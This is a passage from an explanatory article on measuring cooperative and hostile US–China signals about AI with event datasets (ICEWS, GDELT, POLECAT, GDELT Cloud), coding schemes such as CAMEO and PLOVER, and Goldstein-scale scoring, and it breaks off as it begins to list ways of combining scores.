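# Measuring cooperative and hostile signals between the United States and China on AI with event data and text analysis

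## What a record of US–China signals on AI would measure

Event data are structured records of political interactions that list who did what to whom, and on what date. Political scientists have compiled them since the 1970s, mostly from news reports, to follow relations between governments more closely than yearly statistics allow. Text analysis assigns a score to the wording of a document, such as a ministry's statement. Used together, event data and text analysis can trace how the United States and China treat each other over artificial intelligence (AI), on which both governments make threats and offers, sometimes in the same statement.

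A record of US–China signals on AI is meant to show whether a government becomes more or less willing to cooperate when it faces a threat, a restriction or an offer of talks. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to open an AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), and in November Washington tightened its controls on AI chips and Beijing vowed countermeasures. Someone who thinks pressure works and someone who thinks it backfires can both find support in that sequence, so a better answer needs a long series of signals. A signal is a statement or act by which one government shows another what it intends. Each signal needs a date, because a response has to come after the thing it responds to. The record also has to separate American signals toward China from Chinese signals toward the United States, because a single index of "tension" would not show which government acted first.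 Researchers call each ordered pair of countries a directed dyad.

The older statistics of international relations cover alliances, trade, regime type and military strength. *A Guide to Event Data* (Schrodt and Yonamine, 2013) calls these structural data. Most of them change slowly and are reported yearly, so they cannot show what one government did in the weeks after the other acted. Event data can show this, and researchers produce them by collecting news stories, coding them, and aggregating the codes into a form a statistical model can use.

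### One sentence taken apart

On 18 November 2026 the Chinese state news agency Xinhua released *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026), which begins, "China on Tuesday criticized the latest U.S. export restrictions on advanced chips". Under the rule that Schrodt and Yonamine quote, the grammatical subject is the source, the verb determines the action code, and the verb's object is the target. The event is therefore that China (source) criticized (action) the United States (target) on Tuesday, 17 November (date).

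Coding even this easy sentence takes some judgment. The reporter wrote "China" for Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson. The object of the verb is a set of restrictions, which cannot be an actor, so the coder has to infer the United States from the adjective "U.S." A program that uses the publication date as the event date will be a day late. The sentence also includes a vow to take "necessary measures", which looks more like a threat than a criticism. Whether the coder records one event or two depends on the codebook, the written rules for assigning labels.

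The American act that Guo was answering is harder to code because it has three possible dates. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), dated its press release 15 November and said it was releasing the rule "today". According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the agency filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. If a coder uses the date the rule took effect, China's reaction will appear two days before the rule.

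The target is no clearer. The BIS release never names China, referring only to countries subject to US export restrictions and to data centers in third countries. A program that codes only the release's wording might record no target. Schrodt (2012), in *Precedents, Progress and Prospects in Political Event Data*, notes that some policy announcements have no target except "the world". A program that reads the news coverage might pick Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, since the rule adds license requirements for chips going to those five countries. But the rule also covers data centers that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, and Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, treats it as a measure to restrict China's access. China is the sensible target, but a coder needs to know the rule's purpose to choose it, and the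 sentence alone doesn't give that purpose.

China's commerce ministry also responded on 17 November, in a statement that appears in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). With it, the exchange comes to three records:

| Date | Source | Action | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 (or 15, or 19) | United States, BIS | Restricts remote access to AI chips | China, by inference |
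| 17 November 2026 | China, foreign ministry | Criticizes; vows unspecified measures | United States |
| 17 November 2026 | China, commerce ministry | Threatens countermeasures; asks for consultation | United States |

### What a text score adds

The last row shows what an event record leaves out. In the commerce ministry's statement, the spokesperson accused Washington of abusing export controls, declared China "strongly dissatisfied", hoped for a return to "consultation and cooperation", and promised countermeasures if the United States insisted on going its own way. A codebook that allows one action per statement will probably record the threat but not the hope for cooperation. That omission would matter here because a summit between the two presidents was only days away.

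A text score can keep more of this. Suppose a coder marks each part of a statement on a made-up scale from -2 for a threat to +2 for a concrete offer. The accusation might get -1, the expression of dissatisfaction -1, the hope for consultation +1 and the threat -2, for an average of -0.75. Unlike the event code, this score measures degree, and it would fall if next month's statement left out the hope for consultation.

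But averaging also loses information. Three mild complaints and one neutral sentence would average -0.75 as well, though a diplomat would easily tell the two statements apart. The average drops the "if," which hides the difference between a threat that comes with a demand and one that doesn't. The score covers only words, so it doesn't show whether China went on to act.

### Deeds, words, reports and wording

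Much confusion about these measures comes from running together four things that the November exchange keeps fairly distinct.

The rule itself is an action, since it legally obliges exporters to apply for licenses, while the press release and the remarks of the two Chinese ministries are statements. Statements can diverge from actions, and governments can also describe the same action differently. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) noted that, after the September summit, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for the technology. Xinhua kept writing "artificial intelligence".

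Schrodt points out that news reports cover only a tiny fraction of each day's events and that reporters and editors do not choose that fraction at random. Repetition also distorts the record, because local papers reprint wire stories and a program that doesn't remove duplicates will count one statement many times. Schrodt thinks this does little harm in forecasting, where repetition suggests that editors found the event important. But he calls it a serious problem for measuring trends over many years, because the amount of reprinting changes with the news business.

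Finally, the record would also measure how the press words its reports. Global Times, a Chinese state-run paper, ran the commerce ministry's statement under a headline saying that China "strongly opposes" the restrictions and "vows" countermeasures. The Next Web, a technology site, covered the same statement under the headline *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). "Warn" and "threaten" are separate categories in the oldest coding scheme still commonly referenced, so a newsroom's choice of headline verb could change the code for an act of the Chinese government.

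Most event datasets are built from news reports, which they treat as evidence of what governments did and said. Measures of an article's tone capture how the press described those actions and statements. Scores of official statements directly capture what a government said, if the researcher works from the ministry's own text. Only documents such as a published rule show directly what a government has done.

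### Signals that cost something

A record of what governments say would be of little use if they could say anything without consequence. Game theorists call such statements "cheap talk", and both a government that means to cooperate and one that only wants to look cooperative can make them. A costly signal is one that would seriously disadvantage a government that sent it without meaning it.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to make a signal costly. Leaders *tie their hands* when they commit themselves before an audience that will punish them later if they fail to follow through. They *sink costs* when they spend something now, whatever happens afterwards, for example by mobilizing troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying hands, even though this raises the risk of war. Fearon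 finds it puzzling that the logic that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every real case.

Both ideas apply to AI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, cites a public commitment to test and evaluate AI models as an example of tying hands. Its examples of sunk costs include large investments in testing infrastructure, which a government must pay for whether or not it later keeps any safety promise.

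A sunk cost is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere government would accept it and an insincere one would not. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that this condition fails in the extreme case, where AI might give one state overwhelming power over the rest. A state that secretly planned to use such power would gain even more than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm in the meantime, so it would sacrifice at least as much to look harmless. Patell and Guest also doubt that tied hands would work much better in that case, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. The objection is presumably weaker for disputes over chip licenses, where the stakes are lower. Patell and Guest count private diplomatic assurances as a standard example of cheap talk, but they still think that officials who consistently stress the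 same goals give a rival some noisy evidence about what they want.

Governments may also rarely send the strong kind of signal. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues from Cold War cases that states avoid tying their hands because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. Guo's vow is consistent with this argument. "Necessary measures" commits Beijing to no particular measure and no deadline, so nobody could later show that China had failed to carry it out. If Reiter is right, a series on AI will consist largely of statements like this one. It therefore needs a separate column for what the sender gave up by sending each signal, since a count of hostile and friendly statements would give Guo's sentence the same weight as a binding rule.

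### From newspaper clippings to CAMEO

For the first two large event datasets, Charles McClelland's World Event Interaction Survey (WEIS) and Edward Azar's Conflict and Peace Data Bank (COPDAB), analysts gathered clippings and press summaries from Western sources and assigned the codes by hand. WEIS had 22 main categories of action and 63 subcategories. Code 17 was "threaten", with subcategories for a threat with no specific sanction (171), a specific nonmilitary sanction (172), a threat of force (173), and an ultimatum with a time limit (174). Guo's vow would be coded 171, if it is a threat at all. COPDAB had 16 categories arranged on a line from conflict to cooperation, an idea the later Goldstein scale also uses. Both projects treated states as single actors, so an attack by Pakistani rebels on Indian civilians was recorded as Pakistan attacking India.

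Software gradually replaced human coders. In the late 1980s the Kansas Event Data Set project (KEDS) began to download the opening sentences of Reuters stories and code them with its own program. That program's successor, TABARI, matched sentences against dictionaries of actors and actions. Speed soon stopped being a constraint. In a 2010 paper, Schrodt described processing about 26 million sentences in six minutes (abstract in Parus Analytics' *Automated Coding Papers*).

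By then the Kansas researchers had also replaced the WEIS categories, which they found vague and overlapping, with their own scheme, CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations). It has 20 main event types and is used by ICEWS and GDELT, two of the large modern datasets. To check that the switch had not made the series inconsistent, CAMEO's designers coded news from the Balkans, the Levant and West Africa under both schemes. When they grouped the events into four broad classes (verbal and material cooperation, verbal and material conflict), the monthly counts correlated above 0.90 in most of the data. This is good evidence that the broad classes are consistent, but it has little bearing on the finer codes. CAMEO was also designed for studying mediation in armed disputes, which is very different from studying semiconductor licensing. Bagozzi and Schrodt later ran a topic model, a program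 that finds clusters of words that occur together, on news from 61 countries. They concluded that the existing schemes generally covered economic and institutional matters poorly because of their traditional emphasis on violence. This is a serious problem for a series on AI, where many of the important acts are export rules.

### How to tell whether the coding is any good

A measure is *reliable* if it is consistent, so two coders who read Guo's sentence separately should enter the same code. It is *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to. A series can be reliable without being valid. For example, Schrodt recalls that Reuters, in financial trouble between 1998 and 2002, cut its reporting dramatically. Even a perfectly consistent count of Reuters stories would have made the world look calmer in those years.

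Several tests have found machine coding about as accurate as human coding, but human coders are a weaker standard than one might expect. Schrodt notes that in one of these tests, by King and Lowe in 2004, human coders chose the right detailed code only 25 to 50 percent of the time, and that figure excludes mistakes about source and target.

Three more terms describe how well a program finds what it is designed to find. Suppose 80 of 1,000 official statements contain a threat, and a program flags 50 statements, 40 of them correctly.

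- *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are right: 40 of 50, or 0.80.
- *Recall* is the share of right items that the program flags: 40 of 80, or 0.50.
- *Macro-F1* combines the two and gives every category equal weight. F1 for one category is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.62 for threats and 0.97 for everything else; the plain average of the two, 0.79, is the macro-F1.

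The equal weighting matters because threats are rare. The program in this example labels 95 percent of the statements correctly but misses half the threats. A program that never flagged a threat would still be right 92 percent of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.48.

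## Choosing an event dataset

Several projects publish event records drawn from news around the world, so a researcher can download thousands of US–China events without coding any statements. Their usefulness for studying AI depends on each project's sources, how it classifies a passage as a threat, and which years it covers. The years covered matter as much as accuracy because most diplomacy on AI is recent.

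### ICEWS

ICEWS, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, comes from the defense contractor Lockheed, the research company BBN and the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research program. *PLOVER Event Data Ontology* (Schrodt, 2023) outlines how it works. ICEWS assigns CAMEO codes to news stories from Factiva, a commercial archive. It first used TABARI, the dictionary program from Kansas, and later replaced it with BBN's proprietary SERIF/ACCENT coder. The public files cover 1996 to March 2023.

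The data are easy to use after some cleaning, which *Read and Clean ICEWS Coded Event Data* (Cooley, 2018) describes. Each cleaned row holds a date, the name, country and sector of the source, the same three fields for the target, a CAMEO code, a Goldstein value and a quad class (one of the four broad verbal and material classes). Cooley then counts the rows for each ordered pair of countries by month or year. For this topic, there would be eight monthly counts, one per quad class for US actions toward China and one per quad class for the reverse. Before counting, it is prudent to keep only one row per day for each combination of source, target and code to reduce repeat counting of reprinted wire stories, although this also counts two separate threats on the same day as one.

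Researchers can't easily find out why ICEWS coded an event as it did. Only US government users get the source texts, and BBN published its coding manual and some of its actor lists but not its verb lists. Someone outside the government who notices a spike in Chinese threats in a given month therefore can't read the articles behind it or see which phrases were coded as threats.

The end date is a bigger problem. The ICEWS files cover the American chip controls of October 2022 and about half a year of reaction to them. They end more than a year before the two governments held their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, so they also miss the September 2026 agreement and the November 2026 chip rule. ICEWS therefore cannot show how Washington and Beijing bargain over AI, but it does record 27 years of how each government usually answered the other's tariffs, sanctions and invitations.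 Researchers could use that record as a baseline for judging whether behavior on AI is unusual.

### GDELT

The Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT) is still running, and it processes far more material than ICEWS did. Its input is news on the open web. The GDELT Project's *Lessons Learned From Building Global Platforms For Diverse User Communities* describes how the daily event file came to be updated every 15 minutes, how the project added small local outlets around the world, and how, after the Ebola outbreak of 2014, it began machine-translating coverage in 65 languages as it came in. GDELT then codes events under CAMEO. Each event record links to an article and includes a score for the article's tone.

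GDELT 2.0, the current version, has separate tables for events, for mentions of those events, and for a "knowledge graph" of the people, places and themes in each article, according to the Devec subwiki's *Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone*. The mentions table lets a researcher count a statement once even if 200 sites carried it, but only if GDELT's software recognized that all 200 reports describe the same event. GDELT's event totals suggest that it often doesn't. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (Fan 2026) compares GDELT with ICEWS for pairs of countries in years when scholars had recorded a major development between them, such as a new sanction or alliance. GDELT held an average of 4,083 events per pair and year, and ICEWS held 372. Part of the gap must come from GDELT's wider news coverage, but duplicates probably account for some of it too, since governments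 are unlikely to have performed eleven times as many distinct acts as ICEWS recorded.

The growth in GDELT's list of sources can distort trends. If GDELT monitors twice as many sites as it did some years ago, the count of hostile US–China events may double even if relations have not changed. The usual remedy is to divide the count by all GDELT events in the same period. This works if the new sites cover US–China relations about as often as the old ones. If they are mostly local papers with little foreign news, the US–China share will fall even if relations stay the same. A safer check is to recompute the series from a fixed set of outlets that GDELT has monitored throughout.

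The GDELT Project has been preparing a new version, GDELT 5.0, for more than a year, but the break in the data has so far been smaller than the name suggests. The project's undated notice, *Coming Soon*, promised a launch "this summer", probably the summer of 2025. By that September, the project's *Behind The Scenes* had announced a new system for detecting and repairing server faults. In April 2026, its *Scaling GDELT For A New Era* still referred to the "upcoming launch" and set out a plan to move the search tools to Spanner, a Google database, starting with television news. Around the end of June, its *Using The New Web NGrams Dataset To Find Relevant Coverage* described the move as "still underway" and the old search system as struggling with demand.

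The concrete changes in these posts are to storage, search and maintenance. None of the posts announces a new way of coding events, and the GDELT Project promised to continue the 2.0 files when it announced an earlier upgrade in *GDELT 3.0 Coming Soon*. An event series that runs through 2026 should therefore have no break at GDELT 5.0 yet. One could still come, because the project also promised new AI methods in the first notice.

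For now, this in practice affects anyone who needs to search the articles, as a study of AI does. The developers ask researchers to use temporary files instead of the search service. Every minute they release a list of all the four-word phrases in the latest articles, with each article's title and link but not its full text. Researchers can use these lists to find every article that contains "artificial intelligence" or "advanced chip export controls", but they must open the links to learn who said what.

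### What dictionaries miss

GDELT relies on dictionaries of phrases, as TABARI did. *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (Halterman, Schrodt and colleagues, 2023) explains that this approach records no event when a phrase is missing from the dictionary. Researchers worked on the CAMEO verb lists from 1993 to 2016, yet the open-source version still had no pattern for demanding a policy change, one of the most common ways China's ministries respond to American chip rules. Other scholars compared Phoenix, a dictionary-coded dataset, with human coding of protests and violence in Nigeria and found that Phoenix had captured between 0 and 30 percent of the events in five categories.

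The other weakness is that matching short phrases misses context. It treats "rolled into town" the same way whether the subject is "an aid convoy" or "an armored column". The same problem arises in chip policy, where a government can "lift" a ban or "lift" its chip output.

Extending the lists is slow. Halterman and colleagues report that 15 Arabic-speaking students spent a total of 750 hours translating 9,000 verb patterns from English, and that adding more patterns and a list of actors took hundreds of additional hours. A researcher building dictionaries for export licensing in English and Chinese should expect a similar amount of work.

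### CAMEO and PLOVER

The successor to ICEWS dropped both the dictionaries and the CAMEO coding scheme. CAMEO has about 250 codes in a hierarchy, and coders often disagree about the finer ones. PLOVER, which the Open Event Data Alliance designed to replace CAMEO, keeps only the broad event types and moves the detail into two fields, *mode* for how something happened and *context* for what it was about. An arrest, for example, is coded as COERCE with the mode "arrest" and a context such as "legal" or "military".

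Applied to the kinds of acts in the November 2026 exchange, the two schemes compare roughly as follows:

| Act | CAMEO | PLOVER |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry criticizes a rule | 11, Disapprove | ACCUSE, mode "disapproval" |
| A ministry threatens countermeasures | 13, Threaten | THREATEN |
| A ministry appeals for consultation | 02, Appeal | None in the early version; perhaps REQUEST in the later one |
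| Officials hold talks | 04, Consult | CONSULT |
| A government restricts exports | 16, Reduce relations | SANCTION, or COERCE with mode "restrict" |

The context field could help a study of AI by separating a threat about chips from a threat about Taiwan without changing the event code. The contexts that the Alliance and Schrodt mention include economics, diplomacy and cyber-security but not AI, so a researcher would have to add an AI context.

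One drawback of PLOVER is that the Alliance's conversion table drops CAMEO's first two categories, public statements and appeals. This would remove the Chinese commerce ministry's hope for "consultation and cooperation" but keep its threat. The scheme has since changed. The Alliance's page lists 18 event types and Schrodt's slides of August 2023 list 16, with REQUEST in place of DEMAND, so a later coder may have a category for appeals.

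Combining the CAMEO and PLOVER schemes can create apparent changes that never happened. The Alliance classes SANCTION as *verbal* conflict in PLOVER, while Fan's data, which follow CAMEO, count the 2022 American sanctions on Russia as *material* conflict. If a researcher joined a CAMEO series to a later PLOVER series and kept each scheme's classes, American export controls would appear to shift from material to verbal conflict on the date the series were joined.

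### POLECAT

POLECAT replaced ICEWS in April 2023. According to Scarborough's summary in *POLECAT Documentation*, it covers events from 2018 onward, drawn from more than 1,000 news sources in seven languages. As with ICEWS, the texts come from Factiva, and only US government users can read them.

Halterman and colleagues built the coder around language models of an older and much smaller kind than today's chatbots. It goes through each story in stages:

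1. Filters strip out datelines and editorial notes, and discard some kinds of story entirely.
2. For each PLOVER event type, a separate model estimates whether the story reports such an event.
3. Simpler statistical models assign the mode and the context.
4. A question-answering model picks out the actor, recipient, place and date. It answers questions such as "Who held a demonstration?" and then uses the answers in follow-up questions.
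5. The program matches each named person or organization to a Wikipedia article and assigns it a country and a role.

The event models learned from 250 to 500 labeled texts per category. Such models can recognize a threat in wording that nobody listed in advance and use the surrounding sentences to distinguish an aid convoy from a tank column.

Several details of the design matter for measuring US–China relations. The program works out dates from phrases in the text, whereas most older systems used the publication date, so it should date Guo Jiakun's criticism correctly. It codes a whole story at once, so it doesn't record an event again for every sentence that mentions it, but this alone doesn't prevent duplicates when two newspapers report the same event. The Wikipedia step, which gives actors standard names, should make it possible to tell the Commerce Department from the White House.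 Halterman and colleagues say that the ICEWS coder didn't standardize actors' names in this way.

Other choices are less helpful. The filters remove financial stories, but news of a chip rule is often reported in stories about Nvidia's share price. They also delete sentences with a negated verb, because the program could not handle events that did not happen. This would remove "China will not join the talks", which reports a refusal. The question-answering model was weaker at identifying recipients (an F1 score of 0.73) than actors (0.86), and it would probably fail on text like the American chip rule, whose target is unnamed.

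The models can process at most 512 tokens (words or word fragments), which is usually a little under 450 English words. The developers at first approximated this limit by cutting each text after 1,024 characters, which is only about 170 words. In a sample of 20,000 stories, 72 percent fit within 512 tokens. The limit is harmless for a wire report with the news in its first sentence. But in a long ministry statement, the threat often comes at the end, after the complaints and the appeal for dialogue, so the program may miss it.

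POLECAT's main fault is that it produces too many false positives, as Schrodt, one of its developers, told an audience in Oslo in August 2023. Halterman and colleagues explain that this is partly because the models infer events that a story only implies. If police disperse a protest, the model may also record that someone mobilized the police, which is reasonable but not what the reporter wrote. To reduce these errors, the developers publish only events that score above the 90th percentile, and they run a keyword filter over the modes and contexts, which brings back a small dictionary. The high threshold also removes some true events. A researcher studying a rare subject like AI diplomacy might prefer to see the weaker candidates too and discard the bad ones by reading them, but the public files leave the weaker ones out.

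It is unclear whether POLECAT is still current. Scarborough's undated summary describes hourly updates and weekly releases, but no public notice confirms that the weekly releases have continued through 2026. Anyone planning to use the dataset should first check the date of the newest file.

### Asking a language model what happened

The Global Geopolitical Events Database was built by asking a large language model what happened between two countries in a given year, whereas ICEWS, GDELT and POLECAT extract events from articles. According to Xiang's *Global Geopolitical Events Database*, the database contains 833,485 major events among all 193 UN member states from 1950 to 2024.

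Fan describes how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, compiled the 373,020 events since 1960 that involve at least one of 24 major countries. The prompt for each pair of countries and year had four steps: checking which states existed at the time, searching the model's own knowledge and the internet for events in six areas (such as economic relations and security), giving each event a CAMEO code, and scoring it from -10 to +10. The model returned six events for the United States and Russia in 2022. The most hostile was American military aid to Ukraine, at -8.0, and the only cooperative one was the exchange of the basketball player Brittney Griner for the arms dealer Viktor Bout, at +7.0.

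A model that generates event records from memory may mostly recall famous events. Fan compared the database with 4,670 developments from scholars' lists of wars, sanctions, alliances and the like, and found an event pointing in the right direction for 92 percent of them. That is impressive coverage of major events, but it is weak evidence about minor ones, such as a spokesperson's vow of "necessary measures" at a routine briefing. The lists consist of what history books and encyclopedias record, so a model could do well on them by recalling only those events. The records also get denser over time. The share of major-country pairs with at least one event in a given year rises from 32 percent in the 1950s to 80 percent in the 2020s. Part of this rise reflects growth in the number of states and the amount of diplomacy, and part probably reflects how much text survives online.

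Made-up events seem to be a smaller problem than missing ones. Research assistants checked 856 of the model's events and found that three were made up. Their blind reconstructions suggested that much of the remaining disagreement was about which events to include.

Hindsight bias is harder to rule out. A model with information about how a dispute ended may select the events that led to that outcome and omit offers that failed. That would seriously bias a study of whether pressure brings cooperation, which needs failed offers as well as successful ones. Fan repeated the main analysis, on economic growth, using only formal acts such as agreements and sanctions, which sources record at the time regardless of what happens later. The result held, which supports the growth finding but doesn't show whether the database includes the failed offers.

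The format rules it out as the main source for AI signals anyway. Its scores are yearly, so they cannot show whether a Chinese threat came before or after an American rule. They also describe the two countries as a pair, not each side's behavior. The six US–Russia events for 2022 include no Russian act against the United States. Five are things the United States did or said against Russia, and the sixth is the exchange. The database also ends in 2024.

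### GDELT Cloud

GDELT Cloud is a commercial service that uses GDELT's stream of articles but not its event codes. The details below come from the company itself, mostly from its *Methodology* (2026). Every hour the service collects new articles, adds some from selected Arabic and Chinese feeds, groups them into stories, and uses AI models to code events under its own extension of CAMEO. It treats reports of the same actors, act and occasion as one incident, and keeps reactions and retaliation separate. If this works as described, the American chip rule and China's answers to it would appear as distinct events, which a study of responses needs. In one week in July 2026, the company measured a median delay of 38 minutes from article to event.

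Continuous coverage begins only on 1 March 2026. The company warns that GDELT's sources lean toward English-language outlets and that its own coding can be wrong in unusual cases. Goldstein scores exist only for political and conflict events. If the service files an export rule under "economic" or "technology", the rule will have no score, and an average of hostility will leave it out.

The coding rules also change while the series runs. GDELT Cloud's *Changelog* (2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 the company narrowed code 046, "Engage in negotiation", to talks that try to settle something, such as a deal's terms. Talks that only discuss relations now count mostly as visits. The new rule may well be better, since it did better in the company's comparison on 37 of the 42 stories where it changed the code. But the company did not recode older events, and the change came one day after China's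 response to the chip rule and just before a presidential summit. A monthly count of negotiations could therefore drop at that point even if diplomats were talking just as much. In the company's own risk index, two generations of its coder differ by more than 25 percent for about two thirds of countries, and the company advises against splicing that index's series across a change of coder. A researcher should save dated copies of the data and mark each rule change on the chart.

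### The case for a small dataset of one's own

Each of these datasets fails on AI for its own reason, but they share a more basic limitation, which is that their designers wanted to cover the whole world and mostly its violence. Researchers studying two governments and one subject don't need that breadth and can focus on getting each record right.

Halterman and colleagues argue that scholars tend to use large ready-made datasets because building one used to be expensive, and that the tools that replaced dictionaries have lowered the cost. Their "bag of tricks" is essentially the POLECAT pipeline split into parts that can be used separately. One useful part is active learning, in which the program picks out the texts whose labels would improve it most, so that people don't spend hours labeling easy ones. They also tried the approach on an existing hand-coded dataset of political violence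 in Pakistan, to show that it works with categories other than PLOVER's.

Not all of these methods suit AI diplomacy. A classifier that needs 250 to 500 examples per category can't be trained on AI threats alone if the two governments have made fewer than 250 of them, which is quite possible. The researcher could train it on the wider technology dispute, including telecoms and rare earths, or could skip training and have people code everything, perhaps using a current language model to code the documents a second time. Two coders could feasibly handle a few hundred documents a year.

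Fan's results give some support to keeping the collection small. In years with a documented conflict, the average score on the Goldstein scale fell by about 1.5 points in Fan's database, compared with 0.5 in ICEWS and 0.1 in GDELT. Scores in the two larger datasets probably fell less because thousands of routine reports outweigh the few important acts in the average.

The main danger in a custom dataset is that the researcher picks the events, and a researcher who believes that pressure works will notice concessions more readily. The best protection is to settle the list of sources before reading them: every release from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, every relevant White House readout, and every statement from China's foreign and commerce ministries, in the original language, for the whole period. Searching news archives can then turn up events that these sources missed.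 *Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) describes an open, searchable index of more than 1.8 billion news stories that would work for this, as would GDELT's article links.

Such a dataset can also include details that standard records lack, as the November exchange showed. It can record separate dates for when an act was announced and when it took effect, whether the coder inferred the target, several actions from one statement, and what the sender gave up or risked by sending the signal.

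### Which to use

| Dataset | Reads | Coding | Period | Repeated reports | Updates | Source texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS | Factiva news | TABARI, then SERIF/ACCENT; CAMEO | 1996 to March 2023 | User should filter | Ended | US government users only |
| GDELT | Open web news; 65 languages by machine translation | Dictionaries; CAMEO | 1979 to present | Separate table of mentions | Every 15 minutes | Article links |
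| POLECAT | Factiva news; seven languages | Trained language models; PLOVER | 2018 onward | One coding per event within a story | Weekly by design; unclear in 2026 | US government users only |
| Global Geopolitical Events Database | Model's own knowledge and web search | Large language model; CAMEO | 1950 to 2024 | Model lists each major event once a year | Occasional | Public scores, not articles |
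| GDELT Cloud | GDELT's articles; some Arabic and Chinese feeds | Proprietary AI; extended CAMEO | March 2026 onward | Merges reports of one incident | Hourly | Article links |
| Custom dataset | Official texts, checked against news | Researcher's codebook | Researcher's choice | One record per act | By hand | Full texts |

The custom dataset should be the main series for signals on AI. It is the only option that covers the whole period, separates US signals toward China from Chinese signals toward the US, and lets readers check every code against its source text. It cannot show whether a change in tone is specific to AI or part of a wider change in relations, so it needs a companion series on US–China relations as a whole. POLECAT is the better companion if its files are current, because its coding software takes the context of words into account. Otherwise, the companion should be GDELT,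 restricted to a fixed set of outlets. ICEWS can extend the companion series back to 1996, and it overlaps with POLECAT for 63 months, from January 2018 to March 2023, so the two can be compared to see how much they differ before they are joined. GDELT Cloud is useful for finding recent events that are missing from the official sources.

Schrodt advises comparing several datasets or models that rest on different assumptions, as hurricane forecasters do, rather than looking for "one data set or model to rule them all." The comparison is most informative where the series diverge. If the custom series shows the two governments becoming more cooperative on AI in a month when POLECAT shows them becoming less so, either AI has diverged from the rest of the relationship or one of the codebooks has omitted a category. Reading that month's statements should show which.

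## Turning coded events into a cooperation and conflict score

Event codes are labels, so to track whether relations are improving, a researcher has to give each type of event a number and then combine the numbers for each week or month. Most studies of US–China relations take the numbers from the Goldstein scale, which runs from -10 for the most hostile acts to +10 for the most cooperative. The studies differ more in how they combine the numbers. *Working with Event Data* (2012) counts over 500 defensible ways to group actors, actions and dates, including only groupings that scholars had already used, and adds that published studies rarely discuss all three choices.

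### Where the numbers come from

The scale dates from *A Conflict-Cooperation Scale for WEIS Events Data* (Goldstein, 1992). A small panel of international relations faculty rated the event types in WEIS, the early hand-coded dataset. Goldstein then reran several older studies of how great powers respond to each other with the scale, and the results became slightly more significant. This mildly supports the scale, because a scale can detect the same patterns as its predecessors without measuring the distances between events correctly.

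Adding up scores assumes that the distances between them are meaningful, for instance that one sanction at -8 is exactly as bad as four criticisms at -2. That is a much stronger assumption than that a sanction is worse than a criticism, which most experts would agree with. Schrodt and Gerner (2000), in *Analyzing International Event Data*, recall an old joke about the scale for COPDAB, WEIS's rival, that "3 riots equals a nuclear war." Inciting riots scored 44 on that scale and full-scale war 102. They also note that Goldstein's weights are roughly proportional to the logarithm of the COPDAB weights. The two scales therefore put events in a similar order but space them very differently.

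A larger panel might not have settled the spacing. The IDEA project, another event-coding effort, surveyed a wider set of experts, but their estimates never converged, according to Schrodt (2007) in *Draft 0.5B1 of a CAMEO scale*. The note explains how Schrodt converted the WEIS values to CAMEO "on a slow afternoon with a deadline approaching". Schrodt first matched the codes that had exact equivalents and filled in the others from there. Some values near the ends of the scale were also moved up or down to make room for distinctions that WEIS lacked.

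The table below compares the values in Schrodt (2007), in *CAMEO Scale*, with the nearest entries in the *Goldstein Scale for WEIS Data*.

| Act | CAMEO code (2007) | CAMEO value | Nearest WEIS act and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a statement | 010 | 0.0 | State policy, 0.0 |
| Appeal for cooperation | 021 | +3.4 | Appeal, +1.2 |
| Consult | 040 | +1.0 | Meet, +1.0 |
| Express intent to meet or negotiate | 036 | +4.0 | Agree to meet or negotiate, +3.0 |
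| Engage in negotiation | 046 | +7.0 | No separate entry |
| Sign a formal agreement | 057 | +8.0 | Make a substantive agreement, +6.5 |
| Ease economic sanctions | 085 | +7.0 | Suspend sanctions, +2.9 |
| Criticize or denounce | 111 | -2.0 | Criticize, -2.2 |
| Threaten, nothing specified | 130 | -4.4 | Same, -4.4 |
| Threaten sanctions | 1312 | -5.8 | Threaten a specific nonmilitary sanction, -5.8 |
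| Halt negotiations | 163 | -6.5 | Same, -3.8 |
| Impose an embargo, boycott or sanctions | 166 | -8.0 | Punish or deprive, -5.6 |

Threats kept their values, but the values for agreements and sanctions changed a lot. A study that reports a chip ban as -8.0 "on the Goldstein scale" is using Schrodt's number. Some of the scores are odd for diplomacy. Expressing an intent to ease sanctions scores +7.0, the same as easing them, so a promise and its fulfillment each add +7.0. Only military retreat or surrender scores +10. Admitting inspectors scores +9.0, which could matter if the two governments ever agree to verify limits on AI.

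"Consult" and "engage in negotiation" are six points apart, so how negotiation is defined greatly affects the score. Under the 2007 values, each talk that GDELT Cloud's November 2026 rule change reclassified as a visit (+1.9 or +2.8) would have lost more than four points.

It is also easy to look up the wrong value. Later versions of CAMEO use code 163 for sanctions, but the 2007 table uses it for halting negotiations, so a program that joins new data to the old table will score every sanction at -6.5. Some researchers use only the 20 main categories. *An Ordinal Latent Variable Model of Conflict Intensity* (Stoehr, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) lists the values for these categories, in which a sanction counts as "reduce relations", at -4.0, and a signed agreement as "diplomatic cooperation", at +3.5. Anyone publishing a series should include the lookup table.

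### Four ways to combine the values

Take all the events from one government toward the other in a given period. Call their number *n* and their values *g*. The common scores are:

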